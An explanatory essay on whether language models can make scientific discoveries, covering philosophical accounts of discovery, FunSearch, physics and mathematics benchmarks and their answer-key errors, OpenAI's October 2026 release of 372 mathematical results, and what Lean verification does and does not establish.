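# Can Language Models Make Scientific Discoveries, and How Can We Tell?

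## What counts as a scientific discovery

A scientific discovery, in the everyday sense, is finding something true about the world that nobody knew before. Philosophers have not agreed on much beyond that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes uses of the word that range from a single moment of insight to any successful piece of scientific work. This looseness did little harm while the only possible discoverers were people, but it does more now that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce results that specialists check and accept.

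Frontier models, the most capable language models at a given time, match or beat experts on many well-defined research tasks. In 2026 they proved famous open conjectures, some of them in a batch of proofs that OpenAI released in October. Some scientists call this discovery, while others see it as expert technique applied at a scale no expert could manage. The question was still unsettled in November 2025, when the Trump administration ordered the training of AI agents on federal scientific data, partly to test new hypotheses. The philosopher Buccella (2026) argues in *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?* that AI may never automate science.

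### Five questions about a claimed discovery

People who argue over whether a model discovered something are often answering different questions. Five are worth keeping apart.

1. Is it true? In mathematics a proof settles the matter. If the proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, nobody even has to trust the prover. In biology somebody has to run the experiment.
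2. Is it new to the world? Prior work, meaning earlier human results, may already contain the finding or an essential part of it, sometimes in a journal that few people read. OpenAI's science team once announced that a model had solved open mathematics problems when it had really dug the solutions out of obscure literature, as a reader recalled in the comments under Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026).
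3. Could a specialist have reached it by known methods? If so, it is routine expert work, however hard it was. A novel insight is an idea, method or concept that specialists did not have and could not have reached by applying known methods in the usual way.
4. Does it matter? Anyone can chain a few well-known facts together and get a new true one, as RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out. The hard part is finding a result that is interesting and important, and researchers judge that partly by taste and fashion.
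5. Who did the decisive part? The candidates include the model, the people who chose the problem and wrote the prompt, the people who checked the answer, and the earlier authors whose work the model drew on.

Credit for human discoveries is also hard to assign. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used oxygen as an example. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each produced the gas, but Scheele's work stayed unpublished until after 1777 and Priestley did not realize that he had a new kind of gas. Antoine Lavoisier, who built the new theory of combustion around it, thought oxygen was a "principle of acidity" and not an element. Kuhn concluded that the discovery consisted of all these steps together.

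A discovery has to be true, new to the world and significant. People disagree about whether someone must also understand it. A result can meet all three criteria and still be routine expert work, or be due mostly to the humans who set up the search. Even when it is correct to say that a model made a discovery, most people will also want to know whether the work was more than routine and how much of it the model did.

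### New to its author, new to the world

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a useful distinction between two kinds of novelty. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. An idea is H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. If a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, her remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden makes an exception for the case where an adult had discussed the topic with the girl beforehand and introduced one of the key ideas.

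A model that rediscovers a forgotten theorem has shown ability but has added nothing to mathematics. If its prompt contained the key step, it has not shown much ability either.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration finds new ideas within an established style of thinking, or "conceptual space". Boden compares it to leaving the motorway for a side road that was on the map but that the driver had never noticed. Transformation changes the conceptual space itself. The standard example in *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) is the chemist August Kekulé, who had to give up the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could conceive of benzene as a ring, an idea that led to a whole field of chemistry.

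Boden would allow both exploration and transformation to count as discovery. Most of the H-creative work of professional scientists is exploration, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare transformations had opened. The border between the two is also blurred, since even a trivial change to the rules makes something new possible. Whether a given change was superficial or fundamental is a matter of judgment, and specialists can disagree.

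In 2009 Boden thought that combination would be the hardest of the three for machines. Any program can pair ideas at random, but almost all the pairs are worthless, and picking out the good ones takes an adult human's huge stock of knowledge. Language models gained much of that knowledge by training on a large share of what people have written, so sceptics now focus on transformation instead. Cao Yuan, a former DeepMind scientist, argues in Huxiu's *AI for Science爆发* (2026) that AI can only rearrange representations it already has, and cannot abstract a new concept such as "number" or "force" from concrete things. Cao puts independent Nobel-level work at least twenty or thirty years away. The philosopher Carl Hempel made a similar argument in 1985, holding that a computer could not get beyond the concepts in its programming language.

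### Solving puzzles and changing the rules

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn drew a related distinction in the history of whole fields. He described most research as normal science, which is work inside a paradigm, a framework of shared theories, methods and model solutions. Normal science deals with puzzles, by which Kuhn meant problems that have an assured solution and rules that limit both what counts as a solution and how to reach it. For example, a child who arranges jigsaw pieces into a prettier picture than the one on the box has not solved the jigsaw.

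Puzzles can be very hard. For much of the eighteenth century, scientists failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances, which would have meant giving up the old puzzle and defining a new one. In 1750 one of them found out how to apply the existing laws. Some of the best mathematicians in Europe, including Euler and Gauss, worked on fitting Newton's theory more closely to astronomical observations, and Kuhn ranked the results with their finest work.

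Scientific revolutions begin when results that the current framework cannot accommodate pile up and some of them start to obstruct ordinary work. Kuhn wrote that problems of this kind "are not to be had for the asking". Scientists then lose confidence in the framework and look for a replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, no rule compels them to choose a particular new framework, and the one they choose may not explain some things that the old one did.

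A famous open conjecture in mathematics is much more like the moon problem than like a revolution, because its statement and the rules of proof are fixed and specialists generally expect an answer to exist. Calling a proof of it puzzle-solving is therefore no insult. But the proof may still require a concept that nobody had before. Kuhn's contrast sorts problems by what happens to the framework, so it doesn't show whether a proof needed a new concept. The only way to find out is to read the proof and ask specialists which of its ideas they already had.

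### Finding an idea and justifying it

In 1840 William Whewell divided discovery into three parts. The first is a "happy thought", which no method can produce and which occurs only to prepared minds. The scientist then uses the new idea to bind the known facts together, making both the idea and the facts clearer. The last part is verification. Most twentieth-century philosophers narrowed the word "discovery" to the first part, or the first two. They firmly separated the context of discovery (how somebody came by an idea) from the context of justification (whether the idea holds up), a distinction associated with Hans Reichenbach. Karl Popper gave the strictest version, arguing that how a new idea occurs to a person is a matter for psychology and "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". A minority kept looking for patterns in how people find ideas, such as abduction, the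 step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it.

A valid proof is valid whoever or whatever produced it, so doubts about whether models think have no bearing on whether a theorem is true. But checking a proof gives no evidence of how the model found it, so it can't settle questions of insight and credit, which depend on that process.

Whewell's middle step has also become relevant again. *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Whewell would have counted those groups' work as part of the discovery, but on the narrower usage the discovery was complete before they started.

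### How a model produces candidates

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it on text, which they cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the error is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p approaches 0. An algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this over trillions of tokens. To become good at predicting physics papers, a model has to learn a fair amount of physics.

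In a further stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. This way the model can learn solution paths that don't appear in any text, so the common objection that it can only repeat what it has read is too hasty. In a 2025 commentary, RAND treated reinforcement learning as quite different from the approach behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI had already used it to train o3, one of the two models that prompted the commentary.

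What a model has read matters a great deal to any claim that its result is new. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data. Contamination is the presence of an answer, or its key part, in the training data or the prompt. If humans first published a solution after the cutoff, the model cannot have learned it in training, though a model with web access may look it up and a careless prompt may reveal it. Open problems are harder to judge because, although nobody has published the full answer, a paper from another field may contain the decisive lemma under another name. An old result can also be absent from the training data and the prompt. If the model produces such a result without having encountered it, the model has reinvented it, and Boden would call that P-creative.

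An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as code and search. The simplest way to apply one to a research problem is to have it repeatedly generate candidates and test them. FunSearch, a system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built, works this way. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, describe its work on online bin packing, where items of various sizes arrive one at a time and the packer must fit them into as few bins as possible without knowing what comes next. The two dominant rules of thumb were first-fit, which puts each item in the first bin that can hold it, and best-fit, which puts it in the bin that will have the least space left. If two open bins have 5 and 3 units of space and an item of size 3 arrives, first-fit puts it in the first bin, leaving 2 units there, while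 best-fit puts it in the second and fills that bin exactly.

The researchers gave a language model a program that was missing its function for scoring bins, and the model wrote one. A separate program ran the function on a test sequence of items, rejected it if any bin overflowed, and otherwise scored it by the number of bins used. The system saved good functions in a database and pasted some of them into the next prompt with a request for a better one. After about a million rounds, it had a rule that nobody had considered. The rule finds the bin that best-fit would choose, multiplies that bin's score by the size of the item, and subtracts the fourth power of the space that would be left over. A gap of 1 lowers the score by 1, and a gap of 3 lowers it by 81. The item therefore goes into that bin if it would nearly fill it, but may go into another if it would leave an awkward gap.

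This method depends on a verifier, which is any procedure that can tell quickly and reliably whether a candidate answer is right (or, in bin packing, how good it is). Suppose a model has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 of solving a problem on each try. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is more than 99.99 percent for a million tries. About ten of those million answers would be right, but there would be no way to find them without a verifier. With one, a model that is wrong on nearly every try can still be used to find a right answer almost every time, provided that p is not zero and there is enough computing power for the tries. Real tries are not independent, so the formula overstates the chance of success, but the principle still holds.

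Results are much easier to check in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) observes that checks in mathematics and program search take almost no time or money, and that generate-and-score methods there have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biological tests are slow, expensive and often only partly informative. A verifier also checks only what its builders wrote into it. The bin-packing program could count bins, but it could not test whether the problem was worth working on.

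### From "novel ideas" to "not there yet"

The public argument has moved fast, partly because people have changed what they are arguing about. *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (March 2025) describes an experiment in which a model played the scientist in a computer-supported genetics laboratory and was asked to make a Nobel-worthy discovery. The model made incremental findings, but it produced no truly original hypothesis, failed to notice anomalies, and was overconfident about its success. That evidence is about models that are now long out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists were telling the company that these models produced "legitimately good and useful novel ideas".

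In June, a RAND commentary predicted several years in a messy middle ground, with some experts calling language models' output groundbreaking, others calling it obvious, and outsiders unable to tell who was right, because "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzy in practice. Its author hoped to be wrong, and had found no example of a language model producing a new concept comparable to Kekulé's ring.

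In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, told MIT Technology Review, "I don't think models are there yet." Slashdot's summary took this to mean that language models cannot make novel discoveries. The reader who recalled the earlier false announcement also supplied context that the summary had left out. Weil was talking about game-changing discoveries, and he went on to say that speeding up science does not require "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". In the same interview, according to The Decoder, Weil placed the models "at the frontier of human abilities". But the Berkeley statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy told MIT Technology Review that models so far seemed mainly to combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly.

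By June, Weil had left OpenAI. Weil (2026), in *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge*, explained why models were starting to solve problems beyond what humans know. This could have been true at the same time as his statement five months earlier, because a model can solve an open problem without reimagining a field. Some of the apparent change in his view also reflects progress in the models. Weil also has a financial interest in the answer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, reported that by October his new company had raised $215 million to build an automated laboratory for drug chemistry.

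### Capacities or products

More proofs alone will not settle the philosophers' version of this dispute. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025) argues in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* that a discovery is an achievement, which must express the finder's competence in the field and some awareness of that competence. A Roman child once fell through a hole into Nero's buried palace, and nobody credits the child with an archaeological discovery. On this view, current AI is closer to the child than to an archaeologist, because its outputs come from statistical learning that nobody can fully inspect, and nobody can tell whether the reasons a model gives for an answer actually produced it.

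Duede and Friedman reply that this confuses the usual way of making a discovery with discovery itself. Their main example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who in 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, noticed some "scruff" on a radio telescope's chart recorder. She could not explain it, and learned only afterwards that she had found the first pulsar. If discovery required mastery of the field, then she did not discover pulsars, which is absurd. Duede and Friedman propose to judge discovery by its result, so that a discoverer is anyone or anything that exposes or bridges a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell exposed a gap, and FunSearch bridged one, because mathematicians believed that better packing rules existed but did not know what they were.

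This argument relies heavily on the pulsar, perhaps too heavily. Bell Burnell knew her instrument well enough to see that the scruff was odd, and cared enough to keep collecting data, and a defender of the competence view can say that this was the relevant competence. Duede and Friedman also exclude pocket calculators as discoverers, because a calculator only speeds up work on problems that people can in principle already solve. That reason brings back the question of whether a specialist could have reached a result by known methods. The question has to be answered for each result, so judging discoveries by their products still requires examining how those products came about.

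Duede and Friedman do not claim that a model is a scientist or should win prizes, and they grant that the proper discoverer may sometimes be a group that includes both people and machines. They also think the old requirements were useful, because a human who can explain why a finding matters gives colleagues a reason to spend a month on it. They accept that if a model can deliver a finding without that explanation, scientific institutions will need some other way to decide which findings deserve that much time.

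## Physics problems with known answers

It is easiest to test a model on problems that people have already solved, because its answers can be checked against known ones. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues, in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, gave current models 57 problems in theoretical physics, and they failed most of the research-level ones. By October 2026, the best model got almost everything right on a set that looks harder.

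### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Each problem had to be relevant to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors used an unpublished calculation from their notes. More often, contributors changed the parameters of a problem from one of their recent papers so that the old answer gave no hint of the new one. The organisers asked for the hardest problems contributors could devise, and kept those that models could solve. Important open questions are missing because the organisers advised people to publish those directly.

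Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that they can be solved by extending a known result with known techniques. Without AI, a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. The answers were new, and some could have gone into a paper, but finding them was routine work for an expert.

Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, which makes automatic marking unreliable, so the team asked for numerical answers. For example, one contributor wanted the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into photons inside a solid. The team added values for quantities such as the axion's speed and the properties of the solid, and asked for the rate at two axion masses. Each agent attempted each problem once with web search and once without. It got no hints, and most problems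 had a time limit of eight hours.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web search cost $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem. Astra and Opus each had only one run, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

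Removing web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They found none of the answers in public when they ran the test, but some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so they cannot rule out a leak.

### What the solver had to supply

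One of the problems concerns a black string, which is a black hole stretched out along an extra direction of space. The string is in a four-dimensional curved spacetime with two boundary surfaces, called branes, each at an angle of π/10 from the vertical. The temperature is fixed at 1/(2π). The task is to find the Page time by comparing two kinds of minimal surface.

A minimal surface, like a soap film, has the smallest area possible for its edges, and in this branch of physics such areas measure entropy. One kind of surface passes through the black string's horizon and grows with time, while the other ends on a brane and keeps the same area. The Page time is when the growing area equals the constant one, after which the entropy stops rising.

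The prompt explained none of this. The solver had to work out what the terms meant and then do the following:

1. Find or remember a published paper that treats a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Rewrite its equations for four dimensions. The surfaces lose a dimension too, so the formula for their area changes.
3. Solve the new equations numerically, since they have no solution in closed form. They misbehave at the end points, so the solver needs a series expansion there. It can then use a "shooting" routine, which guesses a starting value, follows the equation across, sees how far the result misses the required end value, and adjusts the guess.
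4. Calculate the two areas and find when they are equal.

One of the five-dimensional paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the old calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, only a few other experts could have done it, and that it would have taken them several days.

Astra and Opus solved the problem with and without the web. Astra's output was about 13,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long article. With web access, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without it, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves, but the problem requires the areas of surfaces. Specialists already have the ideas needed for all four steps. The problem is difficult because it requires knowing the right paper and a fair amount of numerical technique, and then not making a mistake.

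### Mistakes in the answer key

The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. The contributors then rechecked their own solutions, found subtle errors and fixed them, which showed that Astra had been correct in every case. These answers are better evidence of skill than ordinary correct answers, because Astra could not have got them from a leaked copy of the key. But disagreement prompted the checks, so a mistake that Astra and a contributor shared could have gone unnoticed.

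Bad answer keys are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review apparent failures on six physics tests. Of the 308 errors they counted, only 19 were the model's. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model zero.

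On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the same model's score rose from 32 percent to 87.5 percent. The second figure covers only the 54 problems, out of 70, that the reviewers had checked and kept, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined closely in Humanity's Last Exam, another widely used test. Some of the low scores that people attributed to weak physics were due to marking errors.

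### What such a test leaves out

TheoPhysEval is strong evidence that a frontier model can do well-posed calculations across theoretical physics about as accurately as specialists, and very cheaply. But the test provided several things that a specialist doing research has to work without.

In these problems, somebody else had already chosen the question. Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes only after somebody has built a theory, decided what is worth asking of it, and turned that into something one can calculate. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find dull, and are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. They cannot quantify this and accept that other researchers may have seen something different.

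The solver also knew that an answer existed. When a researcher's calculation breaks down, she has to decide whether she has made a mistake or the problem has no solution. On a test she can assume a mistake and try again. (Even so, without web search Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible.)

Finally, the problems had known answers to check against, and only the final number counted toward the score. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) lists several ways to get the right number without deriving it, such as trying candidate values or extrapolating a pattern from small cases. Chandra and colleagues report that Astra often gets the intermediate physics right as well, but their score does not measure that. An open problem has no answer key, so the derivation may be the only reason to believe the number.

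The only problem that Astra failed with web search, which no other model solved either, was also the least well posed. The solver saw a curve and had to find a differential equation that would produce it, with at most five terms and no derivative above first order. The contributor's equation used derivatives of fractional order (1/5 and 1/3) and a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. This stretches the term "differential equation", and Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem might seem unfair. They kept it because physicists sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions to make sense of data. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed both features but never found the right parameters. One odd problem is weak evidence, but it is the only one of the 50 that Chandra and colleagues describe as requiring the solver to bend the rules.

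In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the theoretical conditions behind known physics and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without tools or references, the models scored between 19 and 74 percent on 43 such problems. On 63 problems that asked them to derive a published result, they scored between 49 and 68 percent. So at least one model can do much more than recite papers, though people still designed the test and had the reference solutions. Ansari and colleagues gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics. Similar agents had worked on open conjectures in mathematics, but as of September 2026 the agents had not fully solved any of the physics problems.

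### From 5 percent to 97.6 percent

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a similar test in mathematics with a longer record. The research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 original problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

The best score at launch was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-5 Pro then reached 13 percent in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Astra scored 97.6 percent at its release in September 2026, according to Zeeb's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (2026). OpenAI rounds this to 98.

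In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had dealt with errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. These changes can explain only part of the rise in scores, because even if the best model at launch had solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only about a third on the new version.

Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, the opposite of what one would expect if the solutions had leaked into training.

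The people who wrote the problems have also looked at how models reach their answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, judged the models' solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another problem writer thought that models kept failing on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had to prove it when he met the same problem in his own research, and trying to do so might have shown the models that the truth was subtler.

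A near-perfect score on these problems does not mean a model will do as well on open ones. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested Astra on 68 open problems. It solved 3 percent, though Bloom had picked especially hard problems and the answers had to be proofs in Lean.

### From questions to whole projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that can show whether models that do well on questions also do well on the projects those questions come from. The test, called the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, starts with projects that specialists care about, such as finding a new way to make the malaria drug artemisinin. The specialists break each project into scenarios, which are recurring research tasks such as predicting what a reaction will produce or working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum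 (the signals its atomic nuclei give off in a magnetic field). Each scenario has its own questions. The December 2025 version had 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, as well as eight whole projects.

The scores were very uneven. GPT-5 got 85 percent on retrosynthesis, planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it, but only 23 percent on reading NMR spectra. The best model in each field scored between 60 and 75 percent, while GPT-5 got 86 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of science questions not tied to particular projects. Leading models from different companies also tended to miss the same hard questions, so a majority vote among them would not have helped much. All these models are now well out of date, and given the TheoPhysEval results, the best physics score, 60 percent, is a poor guide to what models can do today.

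The comparison between questions and projects is still useful. In each project, a model worked in a propose-and-score loop like FunSearch's. Scores on the projects often agreed with scores on the questions. GPT-5 did well on questions about algebra and gene editing, and on projects that involved finding equations from data and designing gene edits. The models did poorly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and in a related project most of them failed to beat a standard evolutionary algorithm.

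In two projects, the models' performance on the questions did not match their performance on the project itself. No model was good at questions about transition metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom), such as predicting their spin states. Yet three of the models found the complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts it, among 1.37 million candidates in fewer than 100 suggestions. In retrosynthesis, the leading models did well on the questions but could not reliably build a valid multi-step route, and they did not beat older specialised programs. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models in the comparison, did best, mainly because newer ones wrote more invalid chemical formulas partway through their routes.

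High scores on questions therefore predict success on projects only loosely, at least in this small sample of eight projects and one search method. Both exceptions have plausible explanations. Small error rates add up over a long chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 85 percent of the time will complete eight independent steps without an error only about 27 percent of the time. In the search for metal complexes, a bad suggestion did little harm, and the model could use the score to choose which direction to try next.

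Even in the projects, people chose the goals, set out the possible candidates and supplied the programs that evaluated them. For the metal complexes, they also knew in advance the highest polarisability of any of the 1.37 million candidates.

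## OpenAI's 372 mathematical results

Most of the tests described so far used problems with known answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 unsolved problems from most areas of mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was a proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics.

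### One prompt, one agent, three hours

OpenAI produced the results with an unreleased internal model. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, a paid service open to anyone. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000 per result.

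A month earlier, OpenAI had used far more computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It ran 10,000 agents at a computing cost of millions of dollars, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

The simpler set-up makes it easier to work out what the model did itself. People who run a swarm have many chances to steer it, but with one agent and one prompt, nearly all the human help must lie in the choice of problem and the wording of the prompt. However, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. For the other 362, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI suggested an approach in the prompt. OpenAI also said that the proof about the Riemann hypothesis did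 not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used much more than three hours of computing.

### What the release contained

The release had 722 papers on the 372 problems. Leech and colleagues counted what was in them four days later.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a result | 372 | 9.3% of those posed |
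| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% of results |
| Solved in special cases only | about 100 | 27% of results |
| Settled or advanced by a counterexample | 78 | 21% of results |
| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of results |

The share of counterexamples matters because a program can often find a counterexample by search. A single graph can refute a claim about all graphs, for instance, and a computer can usually test each candidate quickly. FunSearch's propose-and-score loop suits such problems well, but it does not suit proving a claim about infinitely many cases, because no number of tested candidates proves it. About four fifths of the October results were not counterexamples, so a fast search through candidates cannot explain most of them.

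The importance of the problems is harder to judge. Leech and colleagues put at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal. They also report that the release appears to include proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models drew up that ranking.

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics, and 17 faults among 372 results is not many. But specialists had had only four days to check the results, more than half of which had no Lean proof, so 17 was a minimum.

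### What a Lean check shows

To check a theorem in Lean, someone first has to write its statement in Lean's language, and these days a model often does this. The statement uses definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics built by Lean's users, or new definitions where Mathlib has none. The writer then gives the proof, which can consist of high-level commands that Lean expands into very small steps. A small program called the kernel checks the expanded proof. It accepts a step only if the step follows, by one of a few fixed rules, from the axioms or from something Lean has already accepted, and it rejects the proof if any step fails.

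The theorem that there are infinitely many primes can be stated formally as "for every natural number n, there is a prime p greater than n." In the usual proof, we choose a prime p that divides n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If p were n or less, it would also divide n!, so it would divide the difference between the two numbers, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p must be greater than n. A human reader accepts this at once, but in Lean the writer also has to justify the steps a reader fills in, such as why n! + 1 has a prime factor.

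A proof that passes is correct for practical purposes, however long it is. But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the problem mathematicians posed. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the translator omits the word "positive", x = y = z = 0 is a solution, and Lean will correctly accept a one-line disproof of the faulty version. Contradictory assumptions in the formal statement are just as bad, because any conclusion follows from them.

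Such mistakes do happen. In May 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported that their work was full of errors. Models improved quickly over the summer, and in September experts were satisfied with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A specialist therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof. The proof about the Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function involved. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for rigging. A problem from a newer field may need pages of new definitions, any of which could contain a mistake. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had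 confirmed that all the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

Human readers have to check any result that lacks a Lean proof, and some of these results depend on each other. One October paper addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for whole-number solutions. The 62-page paper relies on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either by 10 October. A gap in either result would leave the paper incomplete.

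Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. Its kernel would accept a proof copied from an old paper just as it would accept one that founded a new field. Scientific American's report on Slashdot predicted that mathematicians would need months to find out whether the October proofs contained important new ideas or mostly combined existing techniques.

Mathematicians can have a formal proof before anyone understands the argument. In August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", meaning a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers. The question had been open since 1947. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then formally proved a version of the statement. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes, in *Transformation*, that the formal proof was making mathematicians confident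 of the statement, but that they had only just begun to digest Alpöge's proof and connect it to the formal one.

### The year before the release

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the tipping point in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those problems had known answers. The first widely noticed announcement about open problems, made that October, was wrong.

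Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems listed there as "open". Bloom pointed out that this label meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in existing papers, and OpenAI's staff had mistaken them for new solutions. The search was useful, since Bloom, a specialist, had missed those papers, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems. A Lean check would not have caught the mistake, because the solutions were correct.

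Within months, AI systems did solve several Erdős problems that nobody had solved before. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced a set of open problems for testing models, explains why even these solutions were difficult to interpret. Some of the problems may not have mattered much, and it was unclear how hard anyone had tried to solve them. A problem can stay open for decades because few people have worked on it, even if it isn't especially hard.

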